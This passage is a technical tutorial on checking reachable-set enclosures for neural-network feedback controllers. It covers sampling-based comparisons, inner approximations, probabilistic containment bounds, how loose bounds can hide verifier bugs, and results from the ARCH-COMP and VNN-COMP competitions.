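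| 12 | 7.23 | 60% | 0.66 |
| 24 | 10.5 | 44% | 1.28 |
| 50 | 15.4 | 31% | 2.25 |

Every interval in the table is exact, although the last column alone might suggest that the enclosure is accumulating excess. The gap widens because each step adds another random input, and reaching the extreme state requires all of them to push the state in the same direction.

The same problem can arise without disturbances. A drone may have twelve starting coordinates. At step 0, the samples cover the range of each one almost completely, because reaching the limit of a single coordinate takes only one extreme draw. After a few steps, the drone's height may depend on all twelve, so good coverage of the starting box is weak evidence of good coverage by then.

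Repeating the comparison with more samples partly checks how far the sample box falls short of the true reachable set. If ten times as many runs barely enlarge the box, the shortfall is probably small. In the twelve-step example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 runs raises the highest sample from 7.2 to 8.1, a clear sign that the samples have not reached the limit. The check can still mislead if a small region of starting states leads to unusual states and no run has started in that region.

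### Looking for extreme states

Any allowed starting state and disturbance produce a reachable state, so the engineer can choose starting states and disturbances that push the samples towards the edge of the reachable set, rather than drawing them uniformly at random.

If the final state is a linear function of the inputs, its maximum over a box occurs at a corner. Drawing each of the twelve disturbances as either −1 or 1 gives a 91% chance that at least one of 10,000 runs reaches the maximum of 12. Trying all 4,096 corners guarantees it and takes fewer runs. With 50 disturbances, there are about a quadrillion corners and the maximum is 50. The highest value from 10,000 randomly chosen corners is typically only 26, compared with 15.4 for uniform draws. For disturbances that add to the state, Lew and Pavone suggest a distribution that favours values near both ends of the allowed range.

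With a neural controller, the extreme state may come from the interior of the starting set. For example, if the dynamics are x⁺ = x + u and the one-neuron controller is u = 1 − 2·ReLU(x), the next state is 1 − |x|. The interval [−1, 1] then maps to [0, 1], with both ends mapping to 0 and the midpoint mapping to 1. An engineer who simulated only the ends would judge even an exact enclosure to be infinitely loose, because the sampled range would have zero width.

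Sampling the boundary of the starting set is enough if the map from starting states to final states is a homeomorphism, meaning it is continuous, never sends two states to the same place and has a continuous inverse. Such a map takes that boundary to the boundary of the reachable set. *Over- and Under-Approximating Reach Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that the map is a homeomorphism for a class of delayed systems if the delay is short enough, and computes reachable sets from the boundary alone. The one-neuron controller folds the interval in half, so its map is not a homeomorphism. Unless an engineer can rule out folding, some samples should come from the interior.

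A gradient search can find extreme states without prior knowledge of which inputs produce them. Lew and Pavone begin with random simulations and compute the centre and spread of the resulting states. They then use the gradient of the simulation to shift each run's inputs in the direction that moves its states away from the centre, measured relative to the spread. If this takes an input outside its allowed range, they move it back to the nearest allowed value. Finally, they compute the convex hull of all the old and new states, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

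On the twelve-input sum, this works after one update. The sum has a variance of 4, so with a step size of 1 the rule shifts every input by half of the run's current sum. If a run ends at 4 or above, the rule shifts all its inputs up by at least 2, which takes each to its limit of 1 and brings the sum to its maximum of exactly 12. About 2% of random runs end that high, so 100 runs and one update have roughly a 90% chance of finding the maximum. Uniform sampling would need an impractically large number of runs to find it.

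The sum is an easy case because its gradient points the same way everywhere. In a neural feedback loop, the search can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one, so it needs widely spread starting points. In Lew and Pavone's experiments, the search consistently covered more volume than random sampling. For a spacecraft with 13 state coordinates, they chose 100 samples and one update because more samples and updates brought diminishing returns.

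In continuous time a disturbance can change at every instant, so there is no fixed number of inputs to sample. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) instead samples directions in the state space and computes an extremal trajectory for each, which reaches as far as possible in that direction. The dimension of these samples does not grow with the horizon. In the disturbance example, the state has one coordinate and therefore only two directions. One run with every disturbance at 1 and another with every disturbance at −1 give the exact interval after any number of steps.

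### How fast the samples converge

Lew and Pavone prove that the convex hull of the samples converges to the convex hull of the reachable set as the number of samples grows. This holds if the sampling distribution gives every part of the reachable set some chance of receiving a sample. The theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of samples. The twelve-input example meets the sampling condition, but 10,000 samples are still far too few.

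Lew and colleagues give a bound for a finite number of samples. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the whole map from starting states to final states, and let ε be the acceptable error. Cover the boundary of the starting set with D balls of radius ε/(2L), and let Λ be the smallest chance that one random sample lands in any given ball. All M samples miss a particular ball with probability at most (1 − Λ)^M, so the chance that they miss at least one ball is no more than

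D · (1 − Λ)^M.

If every ball contains a sample, every boundary state is within ε/L of a sample, and the trajectories from the two end at most ε apart. The hull of the sampled final states is then within ε of the true hull, provided the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the starting set. Widening the sampled hull by ε on all sides gives a set that contains the reachable set with high probability.

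For the cart, Lew and colleagues calculate that 1,400 samples on the boundary and a margin of 0.02 give a containment probability of at least 99.99%, assuming L = 1. If the true L is larger, this guarantee no longer holds. In a separate test that stretched a disc in one direction, the actual errors were smaller than the bound, and drawing more samples near the boundary reduced them.

The dimension matters so much because it determines how quickly the number of balls grows as ε shrinks. With two starting coordinates, the boundary is a curve, so halving ε doubles the number of balls. With twelve, the boundary has eleven dimensions, so halving ε multiplies the number by 2¹¹, or 2,048. The required number of samples grows at least as fast as the number of balls.

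For smooth problems, Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, prove a sharper bound. If every boundary state has a sample within distance δ, the error of the hull is at most

½ (L/r + H) δ².

Here r is the radius of a ball that can roll along the boundary of the starting set, both inside and outside, without getting stuck, and H is an upper bound on how fast the map's slope changes. Small changes in the input must also be able to move the output in every direction. Squaring δ makes a large difference. For a disc of radius 1 that the map leaves unchanged, boundary samples with δ = 0.1 give an error of at most 0.005, whereas the simpler bound Lδ gives 0.1.

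However, a typical neural feedback loop doesn't meet these conditions. A ball can't roll into the corner of a starting box, and the slope of a ReLU network jumps at every kink. Enlarging the starting set slightly would round off its corners, but some samples would then start outside the original set. Their trajectories might pass through states the system can't reach from that set, so the argument for comparing them with the enclosure would no longer hold.

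Even with smoothness, the number of samples needed depends on dimension. Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many boundary samples when the starting state has two coordinates, and about 45 times as many when it has twelve.

### What is wrong with measured looseness

Measured looseness combines the excess and the shortfall in a single number. If the tightest box is the smallest axis-aligned box around the true reachable set, then

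measured looseness + 1 = (enclosure ÷ tightest box) × (tightest box ÷ sample box),

where each name stands for an area or volume. The second factor is never less than 1, so a shortfall always makes the enclosure look looser. With few samples or many inputs, this factor can account for most of the result.

Measured looseness also depends on the enclosure's shape. After one turn in the rotation example, the reachable set is a square standing on a corner, with half the area of its tightest box. A tool that returns this square exactly has a measured looseness of −0.5, even with perfect sampling. A tool has a measured looseness of 0 if it returns either the tightest box or a tilted square with twice the true area. The measure can therefore rank boxes against each other, but it is biased towards tools that use other shapes.

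A controller that stabilizes the system causes a different distortion. With u = −0.5p − v, the cart's reachable set shrinks towards a point, while the one-step boxes settle at a fixed size. The table compares the one-step boxes with the tightest boxes, so it involves no sampling error. Each gap is the distance between the two boxes' edges at one end of the axis.

| Step | Looseness | Gap in position | Gap in velocity |
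|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 5 | 330 | 0.227 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 178,000 | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| 20 | 127 billion | 0.240 | 0.120 |

Between steps 10 and 20 the boxes hardly change, but the looseness grows by a factor of about 700,000 because the true set keeps shrinking. The analysis can still prove at step 20 that the cart is within 0.25 of its target, just as it could at step 10, so the growth in the second column doesn't mean that the analysis is breaking down.

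When a system spreads its states apart, the enclosure's excess width can grow even if its relative looseness stays constant. Suppose a system has one coordinate, the true half-width starts at 1 and doubles at every step, and the enclosure is always 10% wider. The looseness stays at 0.1, but after ten steps the enclosure extends about 102 units too far on each side, which may be enough to overlap several obstacles.

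Volumes also magnify small errors when the state has many coordinates. An enclosure that is 10% too wide along every axis has 1.21 times the correct area with two coordinates and 3.1 times the correct volume with twelve. Sampling shortfalls multiply in the same way. If samples reach 60% of the true range along each of twelve axes, an exact box has a measured looseness of about 460. This may partly explain why Lew and Pavone found better coverage when they considered only the two position coordinates of their four-coordinate system.

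*Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) ranks enclosures by their Hausdorff distance from the true set. This is an absolute distance, so it doesn't become huge just because the true set shrinks, and errors in separate coordinates don't multiply. For example, if a box extends 0.1 too far along each of twelve axes, its corner is about 0.35 from the corner of the true box. But the distance combines positions in metres with velocities in metres per second, so its value depends on the choice of units.

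A report on an enclosure should therefore give the absolute gap at both ends of every axis, in physical units, alongside the measured looseness. An engineer can compare a gap of 0.24 metres directly with the distance to a wall. The report should also state how many trajectories were simulated and how the starting states and disturbances were chosen. The absolute gap still includes the distance by which the samples fall short of the true reachable set, so separating that shortfall from the enclosure's own looseness requires a better reference than the samples.

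### Inner approximations

An inner approximation is a set guaranteed to lie inside the reachable set. Suppose an enclosure extends to 1.2, an inner approximation extends to 1.1, and the highest sample is 0.7. The true limit must lie between 1.1 and 1.2. So of the 0.5 gap between the highest sample and the enclosure, at most 0.1 is looseness in the enclosure, and at least 0.4 is the distance by which the samples fall short of the true limit.

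Slope bounds give one way to construct an inner approximation. Suppose a continuous function maps the interval [−r, r] to final states, and its slope is always between a and b, with a greater than zero. From the centre, the function rises by at least a·r and at most b·r to the right end, and falls by an amount in the same range to the left end. Because a continuous function takes every value in between, the final states include everything within a·r of the centre's value and nothing more than b·r from it.

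With several inputs, the program adds up their contributions. In the twelve-input example, every slope is exactly 1, so the inner and outer ranges are both [−12, 12]. The calculation immediately shows that the enclosure is exact, which 10,000 random samples could not show.

In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot (2022) apply a more general version of this idea to neural feedback loops in discrete and continuous time. Their tool combines it with zonotopes and computes inner and outer approximations together. On a set of standard benchmarks, they report that RINO's outer sets are about as precise as those of Verisig 2.0 and more precise than those of ReachNN*, and that RINO runs at least ten times faster than either. Neither of the other tools computes inner approximations. The method requires differentiable activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU controllers.

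According to SLEBOK's tool catalogue entry *RINO*, the tool gives inner and outer ranges for each coordinate and joint inner sets for two or three coordinates. An engineer needs the ranges to check the gaps along each axis. But combining the inner ranges into a box does not give an inner approximation. For example, the cart's reachable set after one step is a slanted parallelogram. Every position and every velocity in the tightest box around it is reachable, but some combinations of them are not.

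Inner approximations also lose precision over long horizons. Suppose a smooth controller roughly halves the state at each step, but the program can show only that the slope of each step lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If the half-width starts at 1, then after ten steps it is 0.00034 for the inner range and 0.0025 for the outer range. After 50 steps, the outer range is about 23,000 times as wide as the inner one, so the true limit could be almost anywhere between them.

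A looser enclosure also makes the inner range smaller, because the slope bounds must hold over a larger region. Once those bounds include zero, they no longer guarantee that the function rises, and the inner range shrinks to a single point. Inner ranges of this kind are therefore most useful for measuring looseness early in the horizon, while the excess is still small.

When a system has disturbances, the states an inner approximation should contain depend on which reachable set it approximates. Xue and colleagues distinguish the maximal reachable set, whose states the system can reach under some disturbance, from the minimal one, whose states it can reach under every disturbance given a suitable initial state. Goubault and Putot, in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, examine how inner and outer approximations relate to these two sets. An enclosure is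 meant to contain the maximal set, so comparing it with the minimal set can make it look loose even when it is exact.

Suppose each step halves the state and adds a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, starting from [−1, 1]. After one step the maximal set is [−0.6, 0.6] and the minimal set is [−0.4, 0.4]. After two steps they are [−0.4, 0.4] and [−0.1, 0.1]. By the third step the minimal set is empty, however precisely it is computed, because the starting interval has shrunk to a half-width of 0.125 while the accumulated disturbances can shift the state by up to 0.175.

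Similar logic applies when a program replaces the network with linear bounds. In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) look for the states from which a controller drives the system into a target set. Their outer approximation includes every state from which at least one control within the bounds reaches the target, while their inner approximation includes only states from which every such control does.

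In the state-halving system with λ = 0.5 and a starting interval of [−1, 1], the linear bounds place the next state within 0.25 of 0.5x. If the target is [−0.3, 0.3], the inner approximation contains the states from −0.1 to 0.1, while the true set runs from −0.6 to 0.6. If the target is [−0.2, 0.2], the inner approximation is empty, although every state from −0.4 to 0.4 reaches the target.

For linear systems, the algorithm by Wetzlinger and colleagues guarantees that the enclosure is within a known distance ε of the exact reachable set. Shrinking the enclosure by ε on all sides therefore gives an inner approximation, a set that lies inside the reachable set. If the enclosure has a half-width of 0.5 and ε is 0.02, the inner set has a half-width of 0.48. If the enclosure is narrower than 2ε in some direction, the inner set is empty, but the algorithm can repeat the calculation with a smaller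 ε. The method requires a known ε, which is rarely available when a neural network controls the system.

### Exact limits

For a small ReLU controller with linear physics, the bounds can be compared with the exact reachable set. In the cart's ten-neuron controller, the five neurons in the first layer have kinks along five straight lines, which divide the plane into at most 16 regions. The second layer divides each region into at most 16 pieces, so the first step has at most 256 pieces, which a computer can handle easily.

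Over five steps, the exact set could split into as many as 256⁵ pieces, about a trillion, although the actual number may be far smaller because a small piece crosses few kinks. Exact sets are therefore most useful for checking a method on small networks and short horizons before applying it to larger ones.

Computing the limit in one direction at a time avoids describing the whole set. For each face of the enclosure, Everett and colleagues write the exact one-step problem as an optimisation that finds the state in the current set whose successor lies furthest in that face's direction. They consider this intractable in practice, so they replace the network with linear bounds. But measuring how loose those bounds are requires exact limits for only a few directions and steps, and an engineer can let that computation run much longer than the routine analysis.

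Optimising over the current enclosure for one step shows how much new excess that step adds, because the enclosure already includes the earlier excess. Finding the total excess requires optimising over the original starting set through all the steps. With linear dynamics and a ReLU network, this is a mixed-integer linear program, and its exact optimum is the true limit, apart from rounding.

The solver can be useful even if it does not finish. As it runs, it records the most extreme trajectory found so far and a proven limit that no trajectory can exceed. Suppose an enclosure ends at 2.0, the highest random sample is 1.2, and the solver stops after an hour with a trajectory that reaches 1.7 and a proven limit of 1.8. The true maximum is then between 1.7 and 1.8, so the enclosure is too large by 0.2 to 0.3 and the random samples fell short by 0.5 to 0.6. The engineer can replace the enclosure's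 limit with 1.8, which may be enough to complete the safety proof.

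## What it proves when every sample lies inside

A containment check tests whether every simulated state lies inside the enclosure for its step. A computer can check thousands of simulated runs in seconds, while computing exact limits can take a solver hours. Since simulated states are reachable, a single one outside proves that the enclosure is incorrect. If they all lie inside, the enclosure may still miss other reachable states, because the simulations include only finitely many of infinitely many.

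The first section's incorrect box ended at position 1.3, while the cart could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4. If the simulated positions spread evenly over that range, ten runs have a 94% chance of exposing the error. A box that ended at 1.3999 would be just as incorrect, but 10,000 runs would all fall inside it about 8% of the time.

### Running the check

The engineer draws a starting state from the allowed set and a disturbance for each step from the allowed range, then simulates the run with the original network and the full physics. The simulation should share as little code as possible with the verifier, because a mistake in shared code could cause the same error in both results.

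The program then compares the state at each step with the enclosure for the same step. Using the wrong step's enclosure can hide a fault or produce a false alarm. In the system that halves its state at each step, the exact intervals starting from [−1, 1] have half-widths of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. A program that compares each state with the previous step's interval will accept intervals half as wide as they should be. If it uses the next step's interval instead, half of random runs will seem to violate a correct enclosure.

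The comparison between samples and the enclosure has to cover every coordinate. A drone with twelve coordinates has 66 possible two-coordinate plots, and a plot of height against speed doesn't show an error in the roll angle. If the enclosure is a box, testing each coordinate against its two limits is enough. For other shapes, a point can appear to be inside in every plot and still lie outside. Suppose an enclosure contains the points whose three coordinates lie between −1 and 1 and whose absolute values add up to at most 2. The point (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) appears to be inside in all three plots, but it lies outside because its absolute values add up to 2.7.

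If the verifier split the starting set into cells, each run should stay inside the enclosures computed for its own cell. Testing against the union of all the cells' enclosures is weaker, because a neighbouring cell's enclosure may cover states that the correct one misses. If the system moves continuously and the enclosures are meant to cover the moments between control updates, the engineer should check those moments too. A state that lies outside by 10⁻¹⁵ may be there only because of rounding error, so the engineer should repeat the run at higher precision before concluding that the verifier is wrong.

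### Counting runs that stay inside

When no run leaves the enclosure, the number of runs limits how common violations can be. Let p be the probability that a random run leaves the enclosure at some step. The chance that N independent runs all stay inside is (1 − p)^N. If p is larger than about 3/N, this chance is below 5%, so after N runs without a violation, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N. For 10,000 runs, that is 0.0003.

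The 95% confidence describes the test rather than this particular enclosure. If p were above 0.0003, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a violation. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) gives the general bound as ln(1/β)/N, where β is the accepted chance of being wrong. Higher confidence takes relatively few extra runs. With β at one in a billion, the bound is 20.7/N, so the engineer needs about seven times as many runs as for 95% confidence to establish the same bound on p.

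N is the number of runs, not the number of states. Simulating 10,000 runs for 50 steps gives 500,000 states, but N is still 10,000 because the states within a run depend on each other. The bound covers the whole horizon because a run counts as a violation if it leaves the set at any step.

The enclosure must also be fixed before the engineer draws the runs. If the engineer changes the code until the same 10,000 runs all stay inside the enclosure, those runs no longer support the bound, and the engineer has to draw new ones. Runs from a search for extreme states, as in the previous section, can refute an enclosure, often more effectively than random runs. But they don't count towards N, because they were not drawn from the chosen distribution.

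The same reasoning applies when some runs leave the set. Dietrich and colleagues estimated sets for a linear system from 1,500 trajectories and tested them on 1,500 new ones, of which 138 (9.2%) left the sets at some step. With β at one in a billion, the true violation probability is at most 14.4%. This is a useful result for a set estimated from data, but a single one of those 138 trajectories would have refuted an enclosure meant to be sound.

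### Rare violations can be large

If a fault affects one starting state in a million, 10,000 random runs will miss it 99% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability takes about three million runs.

Such a fault can be large. In the previous section's twelve-disturbance example, the exact range is [−12, 12]. If a program returns [−9, 9], it leaves out a quarter of the reachable states. A random run has about a one in 1.8 million chance of ending outside that interval, so 10,000 random runs all stay inside 99.5% of the time, even though a single run with every disturbance set to 1 would show that the interval is wrong.

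The bound on p also depends on how the engineer draws the starting states. If the engineer draws them uniformly from the starting box but the real cart always starts in one quarter of it, all the faulty starts could lie in that quarter. The bound for the real cart is therefore four times as high, or 0.0012.

Dietrich and colleagues calculate how large a rare violation can be. Let the starting set be a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and suppose that moving the starting state by some distance changes how far the run ends outside the enclosure by at most L times that distance. If the violation probability is ε, a run can still end outside by

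L · ε^(1/d).

With ε = 0.0003, this is 0.017L in two dimensions but 0.51L in twelve. In twelve dimensions, the faulty starts can fill a ball with half the radius of the starting set, because such a ball has only about 0.02% of the set's volume.

Ruling out violations larger than 0.1L requires at least about 100 samples in two dimensions and a trillion in twelve. According to Dietrich and colleagues, this exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that uses only the samples and L. They add that an engineer who knows a valid L can often compute a conventional enclosure anyway.

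A thorough search can also miss violations that exist. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 classification networks to give wrong outputs at chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept 206 of these inputs as hidden counterexamples after gradient searches, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and a second suite of attacks failed to find any. Three established verifiers wrongly verified some of the properties that these inputs violate.

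Engineers could not detect such errors by searching. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version of the benchmark in which every property is known in advance to have a counterexample, so a "verified" result probably indicates a bug. These tests cover single passes through a network, not feedback loops.

### Sets built from samples

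Instead of testing an existing enclosure, some methods use samples to build a set that contains a new run with a stated probability. Scenario optimisation chooses a family of shapes, such as boxes, and finds the smallest member that contains all N sampled states. *From Global to Local* (2026) gives a sufficient number of samples for problems where the fitting is convex, as it is for boxes:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

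Here d is the number of values needed to describe the set, ε is the accepted probability that a new run ends outside it, and β is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. A box for the cart has four limits, so d = 4. With ε = 0.01 and β at one in a billion, the formula requires 4,945 runs.

The formula applies to the sample box. In the twelve-disturbance example, the sampled states from 10,000 runs typically span about −7.2 to 7.2. With 95% confidence, that interval contains at least 99.9% of future random runs, even though the reachable set extends from −12 to 12. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) therefore treats such probabilistic guarantees as weaker than closeness to the true reachable set in Hausdorff distance.

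Conformal prediction resizes an existing set. It scores each new simulated state by how far out it lies. With 99 new states and a target of 95%, the method moves the edge of the set to the 95th smallest score. A further state then has at least a 95% probability of lying inside, averaged over all the sets of 99 states the engineer could have drawn. For one particular set of 99, the true probability typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

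Reducing this variation takes many samples. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) fitted an ellipse to 1,500 simulated states of a Duffing oscillator and then adjusted it for 95% coverage. Keeping the coverage within five percentage points of the target, with β at one in a billion, took 1,047 further samples, while keeping it within half a point took 72,347.

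With the larger number of samples, a scenario method that is allowed to discard some of them produced almost the same ellipse and left out 3,231 states. All of those states are reachable, so the ellipse would be an incorrect enclosure, although it does what its designers intended. It can be useful if the system's equations are unknown or a small risk is acceptable, but it can't be used to prove that the system never enters an unsafe region.

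Testing the original ellipse, unchanged, on 15,000 new states bounded its violation probability at 0.73% on average, again with β at one in a billion. The three authors recommend this simple test for anyone who wants a tight probability bound with few assumptions. A conformal method needs its error rate fixed in advance, and they point out that an earlier paper wrongly chose it after counting the violations.

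### Covering all steps jointly

A guarantee that holds at each step separately may guarantee nothing about a whole run. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, at most 5% of runs lie outside that step's set. If a different 5% lie outside at each step, every run lies outside once. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) discusses two remedies: making the guarantee at each step stricter, or giving the whole run a single score.

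The first remedy divides the accepted failure probability among the steps. For a 95% guarantee over 20 steps, each step may fail only 0.25% of the time. Conformal prediction then needs at least 399 samples to give a finite set, compared with 19 for a 95% guarantee at a single step. The resulting sets are also larger than necessary if the same few runs tend to leave them at many steps, because the calculation counts those runs repeatedly.

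In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested the second remedy on regions around the predicted paths of simulated pedestrians. They measured the prediction error at each of 20 steps, multiplied it by a weight for that step, and used the largest result as the score for the whole path. Without the weights, the last steps would largely determine the score, because prediction errors usually grow over time.

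One study used 50 of its 646 calibration trajectories to choose the weights and the rest to set the size of the regions. With a target of 95%, the regions contained the entire path in 95.6% of cases on average. Dividing the failure probability among the steps instead gave 99.5%, but the regions were much larger.

Scenario optimisation can also fit the sets for all steps together. For the cart with a horizon of 50 steps, the boxes have 200 limits in total. With the same ε and β as before, the formula requires about 44,000 runs instead of 4,945. Dividing ε and β among the 50 steps would require about 286,000 runs.

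### How looseness hides a fault

The extra space in a loose enclosure can offset a mistake elsewhere in the calculation. Take the system x⁺ = x + u again, with the two-neuron network that computes u = −0.5x. For an input between −r and r, the correct upper line for a ReLU neuron is 0.5z + 0.5r. Suppose a programmer forgets the constant and writes 0.5z.

With a lower slope of λ = 0, the upper and lower bounds on the control both become −0.25x. The program concludes that the control never exceeds 0.25r in size, when in fact it reaches 0.5r. But if the program then bounds the state and the control separately, it gets

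r + 0.25r = 1.25r

for the half-width of the next interval. The true half-width is 0.5r, so the enclosure contains every reachable state, and no simulated trajectory can expose the fault.

More steps don't help. After ten steps from [−1, 1], the faulty interval has a half-width of 9.3, while the true interval has a half-width of 0.00098. The correct calculation with separate bounds gives 57.7, so an engineer who compared the two programs by measured looseness would prefer the faulty one.

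The result depends on λ and on whether the program bounds the state and the control separately or jointly:

| λ | Faulty bound on the control | Largest control | Next half-width, separate | Next half-width, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25x | 0.25r | 1.25r | 0.75r |
| 0.5 | −0.5x | 0.5r | 1.5r | 0.5r |
| 1 | −0.75x | 0.75r | 1.75r | 0.25r |
| True values | −0.5x | 0.5r | 0.5r | 0.5r |

Only the joint calculation with λ = 1 gives an incorrect enclosure. It was exact without the fault, so it had no slack to cover the error, and half the trajectories from random starts now end outside the enclosure. The tightest method is therefore the easiest to test with trajectories.

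The fault is still dangerous in the other cases because the same code may later analyse a different controller. For example, if the network computes u = +0.5x, the program with λ = 0 and separate bounds again returns a half-width of 1.25r. The true half-width is now 1.5r, so the enclosure is incorrect.

Zhou and colleagues planted a comparable fault in two real verifiers by shrinking the input region and all the intermediate ranges. On four small convolutional networks, the verifiers falsely reported "verified" only once the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. Every planted counterexample lay within the outer 2% of the input region, so shrinking the region by 5% was already enough to exclude it. At smaller shrinkages, the bounds were probably still too loose for the verifiers to complete a proof within the 100-second time limit, so the fault produced no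 false result.

### Testing intermediate quantities

A simulated run computes the same intermediate quantities that the verifier bounds, so the engineer can test those bounds too. In the faulty program with λ = 0, half of all random starts produce a control with magnitude above 0.25r. Checking the control would therefore expose the error within the first few runs, even though every state stays inside its enclosure.

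Testing only the range of the control would miss the fault with λ = 1, where the program allows controls up to 0.75r. A stricter test compares the control with its lower and upper lines at the same state. At x = 0.4r, both lines give −0.3r, but the network outputs −0.2r. The control fails this test at every starting state except zero.

With λ = 0.5, the errors in the two neurons' lines cancel, so even the stricter test of the control passes. The fault then shows only in the individual neurons. For an input of 0.4r, the ReLU outputs 0.4r, which is above its supposed upper line at 0.2r.

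If a verifier represents the whole step as a computation graph, the engineer can run these tests at every node. Li and colleagues call the range of inputs that the verifier allows for a node its pre-activation bound, and the node's lines have to hold only within that range. In each simulated run, the node's input should lie within that range and its output between the lines. If the verifier has split the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, the bounds for each case apply only to runs that belong to that case.

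For a ReLU neuron, the engineer can prove that the lines are correct over the stated range. The gap between the ReLU and a straight line is made of two straight pieces, so its largest and smallest values occur at the ends of the range or at the kink. Checking those three inputs is enough, apart from rounding. But this check doesn't prove that the range itself is correct, and an error in combining the neurons could still make the final bound wrong. Smooth functions such as the sine need a different proof, because the gap can be largest anywhere in the range.

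### Testing one step from the whole enclosure

Ordinary trajectories test only a small part of a loose enclosure. In the state-halving example, after ten steps the trajectories occupied about a ten-thousandth of the faulty interval. But a step-by-step calculation is supposed to cover, at each step, the successors of every state in the current enclosure, including unreachable states.

To test the calculation, the engineer draws states from the whole enclosure at step t and new disturbances, then simulates a single step. Every result should lie inside the enclosure for step t+1. Repeating this at each step tests the calculation on states that no trajectory from the starting set would reach.

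In the rotation example, the correct one-step boxes have half-widths of 1.13, 1.28 and 1.45 after one, two and three steps. If the program wrongly cuts off each coordinate at 1.2 before computing the next box, the third box has a half-width of 1.36 instead of 1.45. The true half-width at that step is 0.72, so all trajectories from the starting square are still well inside the incorrect box.

Drawing states from the whole second box exposes the fault. Points near its corners move beyond 1.36, and they make up about 0.8% of the box, so 10,000 random draws give around 78 violations. Testing the corners would find it immediately. The violations show that the program's justification for the third box is invalid, although that box still contains every reachable state.

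This test is valid only for step-by-step calculations, because a multi-step enclosure can be sound without containing the successors of unreachable states in the previous enclosure. For the cart with u = −0.5p − v, the first box extended 0.25 in position and 0.1 in velocity, while the box from calculating two steps at once extended only 0.138 in position. The corner (0.25, 0.1) of the first box leads to position 0.2375, well outside the second box, but the cart can't be at that corner because it reaches position 0.25 only with velocity −0.1.

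If the engineer drew random states from the first box and applied one step, about 27% of them would land outside the second box, although both boxes are sound. To test a multi-step calculation correctly, the engineer should draw states from the set where the calculation began and simulate all the steps it covers. For example, if a program calculates five steps at once from the box at step 10, the engineer would draw states from that box, simulate five steps and check whether the results lie inside the enclosure at step 15.

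## Telling a loose enclosure from an incorrect one

If an enclosure overlaps an unsafe region, either the system is unsafe or the enclosure is too loose. If a simulated state falls outside the enclosure, either the verifier is wrong or the simulation and the verifier describe different systems. In both cases, a few quick tests are usually enough to distinguish between the explanations.

### An enclosure that overlaps an unsafe region

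If a simulated trajectory enters the unsafe region, tightening the enclosure cannot produce a proof of safety. If a search finds no such trajectory, the engineer can tighten the enclosure and try again, but this may not settle whether the system is safe.

All of these outcomes occurred in the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled twelve problems, most of them in continuous time. On the airplane problem, three tools found a trajectory that leaves the safe range. JuliaReach's trajectory started at the highest allowed value of every coordinate and left the safe range within seven control periods.

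On the quadrotor problem, JuliaReach's simulations suggested that the controller met its specification, but JuliaReach could prove this only after narrowing the starting ranges a hundredfold. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it for the full starting set, so JuliaReach failed on that set because its enclosures were too loose.

No tool has yet proved that the spacecraft docking problem meets its specification. Simulations look stable, but CORA's sets grow uncontrollably. The specification sets a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target. At the nearest and fastest corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that overstates the speed there by 0.008 fails. JuliaReach did find a proof when it halved the range of starting velocities.

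A simulation of a differential equation is approximate, so a trajectory that barely enters the unsafe region may not be a real violation. CORA therefore recomputes a violating run using reachable sets that start from the run's initial state alone. These sets are only slightly larger than necessary, and if one lies entirely in the unsafe region, the violation is certain.

Rounding creates similar borderline cases. The organisers of VNN-COMP, which tests networks alone, used to accept counterexamples that broke a constraint by less than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory verdicts could then both count as correct. For example, a verifier can prove that the state-halving system, started from [−1, 1], stays below 0.50001 after one step. But a tolerance of 0.0001 would allow a start at 1.00005, which leads to 0.500025 and would therefore count as a counterexample.

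In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its limits exactly and recomputed the output themselves in a fixed software environment. Counterexamples that met the output conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earned full points, but the organisers did not use them to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. An engineer testing a feedback loop can likewise accept only starting states and disturbances that lie exactly within their limits.

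### Four specifications that fail in simulation

Akinwande and colleagues used simulations to find which of their twelve discretised problems violate their specifications. They used the same sampler, random seed and number of runs for every tool. They also bypassed the random searches for counterexamples in CORA and CROWN-Reach so that those tools would compute reachable sets.

The sampler marked four problems: the airplane, a single pendulum and two versions of TORA, in which a cart on a spring must reach a goal region with the help of a rotating weight. Akinwande and colleagues write that a trajectory that enters an unsafe state "witnesses" a failure, while one that stays outside the goal at every step only "suggests" one. This caution seems unnecessary because their specification requires every trajectory to reach the goal, so one that never does is a counterexample, apart from rounding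 error.

Yet CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved three of these four specifications in the continuous-time competition and refuted the fourth, for the airplane. The results are compatible because Akinwande and colleagues had replaced the differential equations with Euler steps, which hold each rate of change constant during a step.

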